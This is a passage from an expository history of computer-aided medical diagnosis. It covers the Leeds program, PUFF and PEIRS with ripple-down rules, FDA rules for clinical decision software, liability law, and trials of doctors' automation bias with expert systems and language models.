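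The other reason was that doctors in different places meant different things by the same term on the form, which Hasman warned could make the program dangerous to use. New users needed training before their answers matched the program's data. Doctors also had to judge whether the program applied to a patient. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients in the Leeds emergency department and had to exclude 341, some because their pain had lasted more than a week.

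De Dombal's group responded by collecting data from more countries. In later international studies with more than 15,000 patients, accuracy varied much less between sites, according to Wong and colleagues. The broader data made the program less dependent on the habits of one hospital, but an average over many countries may not fit any particular hospital well.

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported a test in Scotland that compared a Bayesian program with doctors on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62 percent. The doctors were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond his figures, because a program that is less accurate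 than a doctor can still help if it makes its mistakes on different patients.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across 30 studies of tools for diagnosing appendicitis, some of which were simple paper scores. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool in the hospital that had developed it as when they tested it on new patients elsewhere. A tool that is right for 90 percent of patients with appendicitis and 90 percent of those without it has a ratio of 81. A ratio an eighth as large, about 10, would match a tool that is right for 76 percent of each group.

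The ratio was also about three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool, and it was lower in more recent studies. Developers usually test a tool at their own site, so these effects probably overlap. Some of the difference may reflect bias rather than a real loss of accuracy. Either way, a hospital considering such a tool should not have expected to match the published figures.

### How hospitals stopped using it

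Despite good results in the 1986 trial, use of the program did not last. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports on its introduction in seven health districts in northwest England in 1987. After 12 months, only two districts still used it routinely. Liu and colleagues report that at one hospital in the 1986 trial, use fell from 64 percent of cases to 10 percent as interest waned.

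One reason was the time the program took. Hasman gives five minutes per patient for the desktop version, which is more than an hour a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. He also thought doctors were usually too sure of their diagnosis to check it, much as Hoffer said of DXplain. Extending the program to other problems, such as gynecological disorders, might have made it useful more often, but it also made the program perform worse.

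The program's accuracy could also decline within a single hospital. Wong and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the program at first outperformed all the doctors. Over 15 years its accuracy fell from 78 to 55 percent, below the resident doctors' average, which hardly changed. They attribute the decline to data drift, meaning that the patients, or the way doctors record them, gradually stop matching the program's data.

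Susan Clamp, who worked on the original program and coauthored the article, offers a simpler explanation based on unpublished findings. Doctors gradually stopped entering the obvious cases, leaving only the hard ones for the program to diagnose. If so, the program may not have become any worse at diagnosing a given patient. A hospital that looked only at the falling percentage could not tell which explanation was right.

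### Appendicitis models in two German hospitals

Modern programs that learn from records have the same difficulty. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) took models they had trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis at a children's hospital in Regensburg and tested them on 301 children at a general hospital in Düsseldorf. The models used 38 items, including symptoms, blood tests and ultrasound results.

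The best model for the new hospital was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child with appendicitis above a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The random forest scored 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 in Düsseldorf. For predicting complications, such as a perforated appendix, its score fell from 0.90 in Regensburg to 0.75 in Düsseldorf.

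In Düsseldorf, family doctors and pediatricians tended to send a child to the surgeons once appendicitis was fairly clear, while the Regensburg surgeons often admitted children with an uncertain diagnosis for observation. As a result, 76 percent of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, compared with 57 percent in Regensburg. The two hospitals also recorded findings differently, particularly from ultrasound. In addition, the Düsseldorf data extended into the COVID-19 pandemic, when some families may have delayed seeking care.

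Marcinkevičs and colleagues attribute part of the lower score to the higher share of appendicitis. A higher share alone could not have lowered the score, because the score compares children with appendicitis to children without it, regardless of the size of each group. The findings must have separated the two groups less well.

The original 0.96 may also have been inflated. For children who had no operation, the researchers defined appendicitis partly by the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound and a standard symptom score, and the models received both as inputs. The models could therefore partly reproduce the definition instead of predicting an independent diagnosis. This would have helped them more in Regensburg, where 62 percent of the children had no operation, than in Düsseldorf, where about 20 percent had none.

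The researchers then retrained the models on all the Regensburg children and 80 percent of the Düsseldorf children. The random forest's score on the remaining Düsseldorf children rose to 0.87, still well below the original 0.96. The researchers concluded that retraining could not restore the original performance, but they tested only about 60 children, too few to rule out either a full recovery or no improvement.

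## PUFF and PEIRS, small diagnostic programs in daily laboratory use

PUFF interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco from 1979, and PEIRS added comments to blood test reports in Sydney from about 1990. Each program worked in one laboratory, on results already in the laboratory's computer. They therefore avoided two difficulties of the Leeds program, which relied on findings that doctors recorded differently in each hospital and took several minutes of a doctor's time per patient.

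### PUFF's draft reports

A breathing test measures how much air the lungs hold, how fast the patient can move it and how well gases pass between the lungs and the blood. Before PUFF, a lung specialist studied the figures and dictated an interpretation for a typist. The specialists had tried to define their method as a step-by-step procedure but found this hard. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) reports that they made more progress by writing if-then rules in EMYCIN, the shell made from MYCIN. Within a few months they had a small program that worked well on some lung abnormalities.

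Rule 11 gives evidence of 0.5 for moderate airway obstruction and adds a sentence about it to the report. It applies if airflow in the middle of a forced breath out is 35 to 45 percent of the predicted value and the total volume breathed out is above 80 percent. It also applies if the airflow is 25 to 35 percent and the volume is below 80 percent, presumably because someone who breathes out less air will also move it more slowly.

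In May 1980, PUFF reported on a 69-year-old woman whose flow was 39 percent of the predicted value and whose volume was 86 percent, which met the rule's first set of conditions. It diagnosed moderately severe obstruction of the kind seen in emphysema. A doctor had dictated the same diagnosis in 1976 from almost identical measurements. The doctor saw "virtually no change" after she took a drug to open her airways, while PUFF reported moderate improvement in airflow. In both tests, the air she could breathe out in one second rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 liters.

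The research version had 64 rules and ran on a large computer at Stanford. For daily use, the team rewrote PUFF in BASIC, a simpler programming language, so that it could run on the hospital's own minicomputer, and expanded it to 400 rules. This version read the measurements from a file without prompting the user. A specialist checked each draft report, edited it on the computer if necessary and signed the printed copy. By 1983 PUFF was handling about ten patients a day and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases.

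Specialists accepted about 85 percent of PUFF's drafts unchanged. In most of the others, they only added a sentence comparing the results with those from an earlier visit, which PUFF could not do because it considered one visit at a time.

### Agreement with two specialists

The team adjusted the rules on 107 old cases until its own expert was satisfied, then froze them and ran PUFF on 144 new ones. The expert and a doctor from another medical center interpreted the same cases separately. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one grade of severity, except that "normal" did not agree with "mild".

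| Diagnosis | The two doctors agreed | PUFF agreed with its own expert | PUFF agreed with the outside doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Obstructed airways | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Restricted lung volume | 92% | 99% | 85% |
| Poor gas transfer | 90% | 91% | 85% |
| Overall | 92% | 96% | 89% |

PUFF agreed with the outside doctor almost as often as its own expert did. But its 96 percent agreement with that expert mainly measures how well the rules copied one person. PUFF reported poor gas transfer in 52 patients and its expert in 53, while the outside doctor reported it in only 35. The study could not show who was right because it did not check their opinions against an independent diagnosis.

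Aikins and colleagues also reported that changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered how others behaved. The research and hospital versions had also become incompatible, so a change to one could be hard to repeat in the other.

### PEIRS and the pathologist who maintained it

A group in Sydney had the same trouble on a larger scale. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces PEIRS back to Garvan-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute that added advice for family doctors to biochemistry reports. Garvan-ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use. The staff who maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989 found the work frustrating. They also noticed that a specialist who was asked about a conclusion justified it by pointing to features of the case, rather than describing how he had reached it.

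The group built PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, around that habit. It went into service with little knowledge in it, and a pathologist corrected it as errors appeared in real reports. In nine months of operation it acquired more than 950 rules, about five per working day, covering thyroid tests, blood gases and several other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the upkeep alongside his normal work, without programming. Paul Compton, a computer scientist who has worked on the method for more than 30 years, reports on his home page that PEIRS eventually had 2,000 rules.

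### Ripple-down rules, step by step

The method is called ripple-down rules. *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Preston, Compton and colleagues, illustrates part of it with TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. The following invented example extends theirs.

Suppose the program has one thyroid rule, Rule 1, which adds the comment "Suggests an underactive thyroid" to the report if TSH is above 6. The pathologist wrote the rule for a woman with a TSH of 20 and low thyroid hormone, and the program stored her results with it.

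1. Another woman's results arrive, with a TSH of 6.5 and normal thyroid hormone. Rule 1 applies, so her draft report carries its comment.
2. The pathologist rejects the comment and chooses "Borderline, repeat the test" instead.
3. The program displays the stored case beside the new one and asks for a condition that is true of the new patient and false of the earlier one. It would refuse "female", since both are women. The pathologist picks "TSH below 8", which it accepts.
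4. The program adds this as Rule 2, an exception attached to Rule 1, and stores the new case with it.

From then on, whenever Rule 1 applies, the program also tries Rule 2, and the last rule that applies supplies the comment. A patient with a TSH of 20 still gets the original comment, and one with a TSH of 7 gets the new one. If a patient with a TSH of 7 is taking thyroid tablets, the pathologist can attach a further exception to Rule 2. Nobody edits or deletes an old rule, so a correction can affect only patients to whom the corrected rule applies, and the pathologist can add it without knowing what the other 2,000 rules contain.

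PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case. If a report needed both a thyroid comment and a blood gas comment, the pathologist had to write rules for the combination, which led to duplication. A later version allowed several conclusions per case. Each new rule had to exclude every stored case that could reach it, but in practice specialists wrote a precise enough rule after looking at two or three of those cases. In the commercial program that followed PEIRS, adding a rule took about a minute, even when the program already had thousands of rules.

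### What the check against old cases misses

The check covers only stored cases, and the program stores only cases that led to a new rule. Suppose that before Rule 2 existed, the program had correctly reported an underactive thyroid in a man with a TSH of 7 and low thyroid hormone. Rule 2 would now label the same results borderline, but the check would miss the error because his case was never stored. Preston and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not amount to "total validation".

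An error of this kind is noticed only if someone reads the next such report. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues wrote that a person would normally need to check all the output of a system like this. They tried to reduce the work by having the program warn the pathologist whenever a result fell outside the range of earlier results for the rules that applied. In a first trial, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned of every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases.

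In larger tests with a simulated expert, the warnings caught many errors but not all. One reason is that the program checked each result separately. If a TSH of 7 and a low thyroid hormone level had each appeared in earlier cases, the program might not give a warning, even if the two had never appeared together.

### Why the two programs fitted laboratory work

PUFF used measurements from the laboratory's instruments and PEIRS used the laboratory's test results, so neither program needed the long typed consultation that had helped keep MYCIN from being used on hospital wards.

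The range of conclusions was also small. PUFF dealt with three kinds of abnormality and their severity and subtypes, compared with INTERNIST-1's 500 diseases. Garvan-ES1 sorted thyroid results into 60 classes, but these were standard comments that a pathologist would otherwise have written repeatedly. The drafts therefore saved time for the specialist who had to check them, and neither program depended on a doctor deciding to ask for help.

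A specialist read each draft before it left the laboratory and caught many errors almost at once, but only those visible in the results. If the specialist shared a mistaken belief built into the rules, as PUFF's expert could easily have done, the mistake would have stayed in the report, and nothing in the laboratory's routine would have revealed the patient's actual illness.

### Careful reading or a formality

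PUFF's record gives little evidence of how closely the specialists read its drafts. An 85 percent acceptance rate could result from a quick glance or from careful study, particularly if the specialists shared the judgments in the rules.

The commercial successor to PEIRS is better documented. Pacific Knowledge Systems, an Australian company, sold it first as Labwizard and later as RippleDown. By 2009 it had processed about 30 million patient reports in 14 laboratories. Richards wrote that year that a human expert and a machine expert had both reviewed the report the family doctor received.

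Compton (2013), in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown*, analyzed logs of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4 percent of them automatically, without anyone reading them. Once a pathologist had seen enough correct reports of one type, he could set the percentage to release automatically, and the program picked the rest at random for checking. In 23 knowledge bases whose first months appear in the logs, the share released automatically reached 38 percent in the first month of automatic release and 77 percent in the third.

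Staff changed 9.7 percent of the reports they did check, so they were evidently not approving everything unread. But many of these changes did not correct errors. Some comments were notes to the laboratory's own staff, such as a reminder to recheck a suspect result, and deleting one counted as a change. Senior trainees also reportedly liked to reword comments in their own style. Only 3.5 percent of the changed reports, or about 0.3 percent of all those checked, led to a new rule. Compton suggests that this may be the best measure of genuine errors.

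This rate probably understates the errors, because an error leads to a rule only if the reader notices it and refers it, and a senior pathologist then agrees. One laboratory, which wrote detailed letters about bone density and read every one, changed 2.5 percent of its reports. Of those changes, 53 percent led to a rule, which is 1.3 percent of all its reports and about four times the overall rate. Bone density letters may be harder to get right, but other laboratories may also have corrected errors without recording them as rules. The figures also come from a vendor's white paper, written by a developer of the method.

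One knowledge base shows how ambiguous such logs are. Staff initially changed about 7 percent of its drafts, but the rate fell almost to zero after they added seven rules. It rose again as automatic release increased, and staff added 43 more rules. The rate then dropped to zero without further additions. Compton attributes this drop to readers deciding that their small changes were not worth making, but the log would look the same if they had stopped reading closely. To tell the difference, a laboratory would have to mix wrong drafts in with the real ones and count how many the readers caught.

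For the 6.4 million reports released automatically, there were no readers to test. In a study of Valab, a rival program that only decides whether results can be released, seven specialists reviewed 591 blood reports that the program had processed. Valab had released 29 percent of the reports that the specialists' consensus would have held back for a person to check. The specialists disagreed widely, with individuals willing to release anywhere from 75 to 95 percent of the reports, so not all of these releases were clear mistakes.

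### What became of them

PUFF's approach moved to the personal computer. *Pulmonary diagnostic system* (Fallat, Hsu and colleagues, 1989), a patent belonging to Medical Graphics Corporation, covers "Micropuff", which flags abnormal measurements and then applies rules to write the interpretation. One of the named inventors, Robert Fallat, was among the doctors behind PUFF. Computer-written interpretations of breathing tests are still available. SpirXpert's *Software for interpreting pulmonary function* offers examples to trainees and doctors, with a notice that the professional remains solely responsible for the patient.

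PEIRS's method is also still in laboratory use, in the RippleDown software from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which became Beamtree in 2021. The company's *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017) says a specialist must approve the first report of each kind, and the laboratory may then automate none, some or all of the identical ones. The software comes without medical knowledge, according to the company's *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021), and each customer's specialists write their own rules. This avoids the difficulty the Leeds team had in moving its numbers between hospitals, but each laboratory must maintain its own rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) found from usage logs that specialists keep adding rules for years.

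In August 2026, *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* described a recent installation at La Fe hospital in València, Spain, where the laboratory uses an Abbott product built on RippleDown to look for chronic kidney disease in tests ordered by family doctors. The program retrieves each patient's earlier results, so it can detect a decline over time, which PUFF could not do. The hospital's study team designed all the rules for kidney disease.

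*Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents PEIRS as a model for programs that help diagnose dementia. In one example, specialists' rules would interpret a set of test results, and a language model would then draft a plan for the doctor. Coauthor Byeong Ho Kang helped develop ripple-down rules, so the endorsement is not independent.

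## The doctor as safeguard in law and in trials

At PUFF's hospital, a specialist checked and signed every report. Nearly all medical expert systems relied on a competent doctor to review the program's advice and make the decision. If this worked, a program's mistake could harm a patient only when the doctor missed it too. Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, put this idea first among their guiding principles. They wrote that trained people are still the best at caring for other people, so software should have no power to overrule a human decision. Randolph Miller, the third author, had helped build INTERNIST-1.

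In the United States, this assumption also kept most diagnostic programs unregulated. How well doctors work as a safeguard depends on how often they notice that a program is wrong, which researchers have since measured in several ways.

### Competent human intervention

A 1976 law requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate products intended to diagnose or treat disease. A diagnostic program could fit that description, but its legal position was unclear. In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985) asked what legal status a program that gives medical advice has, who should use it, and how regulators, doctors and patients could tell whether it was safe. They also asked whether programs could communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings, and found few definitive answers to these questions.

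In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy that, according to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, exempted four kinds of software from registration and from the requirement to notify the agency before sale. These were general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners wrote for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that provided an opportunity for "competent human intervention".

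A 1989 draft explained the last phrase. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) recounts that the agency would not actively oversee software intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". Its example was a system whose output a clinician could check using judgment and experience. DXplain and QMR easily met this condition because they only showed a doctor a list of diseases, but a program that adjusted a patient's drug infusion by itself would not have met it.

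By 1996 the FDA had applied the test case by case and found two problems. Some manufacturers had sold software without the required submission even though it was an accessory to a regulated device. Programs had also become so complex that it was increasingly hard to tell whether practitioners understood them well enough to recognize a significant error. The second problem was more serious, because the exemption made sense only if doctors could recognize errors.

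The FDA and the National Library of Medicine called a public workshop for September 1996. According to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), the software industry had no common position, partly because it knew little about the agency's plans. One representative worried that the FDA might go on to regulate health-related satellites and modems.

In *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*, Miller and Gardner (1997) replied on behalf of a group of medical informatics, library and nursing organizations. They proposed that the FDA exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk systems that gave people little chance to intervene. Hospitals would oversee the rest through local committees, and vendors would adopt a code of good business practice.

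Local oversight could catch a program that became less accurate in a new hospital, as the Leeds program had, because a local committee could see the results for its own patients. But each hospital would need people with the skill and time to check, and a small hospital might have neither.

### The 2016 statute and its four conditions

FDA withdrew the old draft policy in 2005. In December 2016 Congress put a version of the same idea into law, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

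1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the program.

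The fourth condition is narrower than competent human intervention. Under the old wording, it might have been enough that a doctor could reject a program's advice, but the new wording requires that the doctor have a way to judge it. FDA at first read the condition so strictly that a doctor who could always meet it would have little need for the program. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes a draft guidance under which the user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software.

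The final guidance of 2022 was also strict in treating a program as a device if the program gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A list makes the doctor choose, but most entries on the lists from DXplain and its rivals had been wrong.

In January 2026 FDA relaxed this. It still considers a program with a single specific output to be a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA did not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

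According to National Law Review, FDA also dropped urgency as a reason for failing the third condition but still considers it under the fourth. It does so because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's advice when their own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. A doctor in a hurry has less time to consider anything besides the program's advice, so FDA does not accept that a program for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review.

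### MYCIN and a language model under the same test

FDA's examples of programs it would not regulate include one similar to MYCIN that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The table applies the four conditions to MYCIN's meningitis advice and to a language model that reads a patient's notes. FDA has not ruled on either case, so the entries are only an interpretation of its guidance.

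| Condition | MYCIN advising on meningitis | Language model reading a patient's notes |
|---|---|---|
| No images or instrument signals | Met, since the doctor typed in findings and test results | Met for text, but not if the model also reads a scan |
| Works with medical information | Met | Met for ordinary clinical notes |
| Recommends to a professional | Met, or covered by FDA's relaxed policy on single answers | Met for a doctor, but not for a patient |
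| Basis open to independent review | Rules open to inspection, but the decision is probably too urgent | Depends on what the product shows the doctor |

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that a developer explain in plain language how it built and tested the program, describe the underlying data and report how well the program performed. The doctor should also see which facts about the patient mattered and whether any expected information was missing. FDA doesn't require a doctor to follow every calculation, and its guidance expressly allows for machine learning.

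MYCIN's WHY command printed the rule the program was using. A language model can write a convincing reason for its answer, but that text is not a record of how the model reached it. A doctor may also know too little about the data. FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The agency would regulate it because the doctor could not tell which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables had influenced the recommendation. Developers of general language models seldom disclose much more than the developer in this example. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* warns companies to consider whether their training data are accessible enough for independent review.

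A product would have a much better chance if it used a language model to find a clinical guideline and then showed the relevant passage beside the patient's facts. The doctor could then check the advice against the guideline, even without knowing how the model found it.

Radiology shows how fine the line is between software the FDA regulates and software it leaves alone. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute saw two uses described in the 2026 guidance as a reversal of the FDA's earlier position. Under that guidance, the FDA would leave alone a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis. If the program measured anything in the image itself, it would be a regulated device.

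The test mostly does not apply to general chatbots because their makers do not sell them for medical purposes. MedTech Dive reports that these chatbots currently fall outside FDA's authority, and quotes a lawyer as saying that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A government spokesperson told the publication that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI.

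*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, appears to contradict this. It describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation. But a fixed protocol in the product determines the medical decisions, which may be why the government does not count it.

In a discussion paper released in August 2026, FDA considers testing such products somewhat as doctors are tested, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The tests would cover false confidence, settling on a diagnosis too early and the risk of automation bias. FDA would judge how directive a program is by the substance of its output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring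 afterward. None of this is policy yet. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice.

### Liability for following advice and for ignoring it

If a doctor follows bad advice from a diagnostic program and the patient comes to harm, the patient can sue the doctor for negligence, meaning care below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. Suing the program's maker is harder. In American law, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful, while the provider of a service is normally liable only for negligence. A diagnostic program has features of both a product and a service. Legal writers of the 1980s expected courts to rely mainly on negligence and to decide case by case, but for decades there were hardly any cases.

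The doctor's presence also helps the maker, which can argue that the doctor's decision, not the program, caused the harm. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an analysis of Australian law, finds that the clinician's independent decision also helps shield developers from the regulator's attention. A developer may therefore have less reason to prevent errors that a doctor is supposed to catch.

A doctor can also be at fault for not using a computer. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, argued that as computers became common, failing to use them might violate professional custom, and that even before then a doctor might be liable for ignoring an accessible system that reduced the risk to patients. American courts had accepted similar reasoning in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm, and the court held the tugs' owner responsible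 for not having working radios to receive weather forecasts, although most tugs had none.

A doctor who disagrees with a program faces two legal risks. Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), thought the safest course was to keep to standard care and use AI mainly to confirm it. This would protect the doctor but waste any good advice that departed from usual practice.

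Ignoring a program's warning may look worse to a jury than missing something unaided. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. When an AI program had flagged the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, 73 percent did. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50 percent did, but the difference from 56 percent could be due to chance. The participants read a short description and did not deliberate as a real jury would, but the result suggests that doctors have a legal reason to defer to a program even when they think it is wrong.

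### Safety rules inside the program

The British researchers John Fox and Subrata Das wanted developers to do more of the safety work themselves. In *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book on AI in hazardous applications, they argued that a program can apply its knowledge correctly and still cause harm, so developers had to treat safety as a separate task from getting the medical knowledge right.

The first part of this task was hazard analysis, which engineers already used for chemical plants and aircraft. The team goes through the system step by step and asks what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it would be, and what would prevent it. For example, a program that advised on chemotherapy might correctly calculate a dose from an out-of-date blood count and endanger a patient whose white cells had since fallen. To prevent this, the team could make the program recommend a dose only if the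 count was recent.

Since no team can foresee every combination of events, Fox and Das also wanted the program to apply explicit safety rules as it ran. These rules would be general, such as a rule against any action that makes an existing hazard worse, and would be separate from the rules that chose a treatment. The idea had a precedent in Austrian railway signaling, where one program proposed a command and another, with its own safety rules, could block it.

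In John McCarthy's cholera example, such a rule might have made MYCIN check whether the patient was likely to die before the treatment worked. But someone would still have had to write the rule and enter how fast cholera kills. Fox and Das's method applies knowledge engineering to hazards, so it is also slow and limited to what somebody thought to include. They supported it with engineering practice and worked examples, not with trials showing fewer injured patients. The method's advantage is that fatigue doesn't affect a safety rule, as it may affect a doctor at the end of a night shift.

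### Iliad and QMR in the hands of doctors

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf reported the main trial of doctors using the older diagnostic programs in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999). They objected that most studies had measured the accuracy of the computer alone. They recruited 216 faculty doctors, residents and medical students at three academic medical centers. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases, first unaided and then with either Iliad or QMR, and listed up to six possible diagnoses each time.

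The right diagnosis was on the list in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent after it. Students gained the most. When students are excluded, accuracy rose from 46.4 to 50.8 percent, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*.

The net gain of about six percentage points is the difference between the roughly 12 percent of cases in which the participant added the right diagnosis after using the program and the roughly 6 percent in which the participant initially had the right diagnosis but then dropped it. Participants gave up about 15 percent of the answers they had initially got right (6/39.5) and corrected about 20 percent of those they had got wrong (12/60.5).

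The trial had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so a second look alone might explain some of the changes. It also used written summaries, so dropping the right diagnosis harmed no patient. Still, it is good evidence that a competent doctor does not simply filter out a program's mistakes and keep its useful suggestions.

Later studies of other programs were more favorable. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 doctors and students used Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes, or 12.5 percent, and deleted none. However, they dropped at least one important test from their plan in 44 episodes and an important treatment step in 24.

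In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians each diagnosed eight cases of childhood joint and related diseases. They missed even the right category of disease in 28 percent of cases before using the software and in 15 percent after. That gain is much larger than Iliad's or QMR's. The program covered a narrow specialty, and emergency doctors, who probably see few such patients, improved more than rheumatologists and generalists.

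The timing of the advice may also matter. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports a randomized trial in which family doctors questioned simulated patients on a computer. Doctors given a list of possible diagnoses at the start were right about six percentage points more often than those given none. Doctors given suggestions only after gathering their own information did hardly any better than those given none. This supports Harry Pople's old concern about doctors who hold on to their first idea of a case.

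### Misled by a reading of a heart tracing

Many machines that record electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, also print an interpretation. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, tested how these interpretations affected 30 internal medicine residents. The residents read ten tracings, some with the computer's interpretation and some without, and the researchers compared the residents' findings with those of experts.

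| Computer's interpretation | Findings right without it | Findings right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The fall from 56.7 to 48.3 percent could have been due to chance, but the difference on another measure was much clearer. Residents who did not see the computer's wrong interpretation made the same mistake 35 percent of the time. Among those who saw it, 68 percent agreed with it, even though they could check it against the tracing in front of them, as FDA had envisioned in its 1989 policy.

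Even so, the computer helped on average. If *q* is the share of findings it interprets correctly, the expected change in the residents' accuracy, in percentage points, is

15.0*q* − 8.4(1 − *q*).

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 0.36, so even a fairly poor program would raise average accuracy. That is a low standard, and it gives every finding equal weight. A program could meet it by helping doctors read many minor abnormalities correctly, even if it also led them to overlook a few heart attacks.

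Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 80 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the correct rating for 82 percent when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

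### Doctors working with language models

The first well-known randomized trial with a language model found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone, given a carefully written prompt, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

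The doctors with GPT-4 therefore made little use of its reasoning, which was better than their own. They may not have known how to question it, or may have trusted their first impression over its answer. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it is also a failure of review, because a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad will sometimes reject good advice.

Results in 2025 were better. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on patient care decisions, such as whether to start a drug or order another test. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This time, the doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

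Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed an AI system to work with doctors and tested it with 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. In both cases, the system compared the two opinions and pointed out where they differed. Average accuracy was 85 percent for those who saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent for those who saw it second, compared with 75 percent using ordinary references. The trial found no clear advantage in having doctors give their opinion first, although doing so might be expected to help them review the AI's analysis more independently.

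Unlike these three trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, deliberately gave some doctors wrong AI advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

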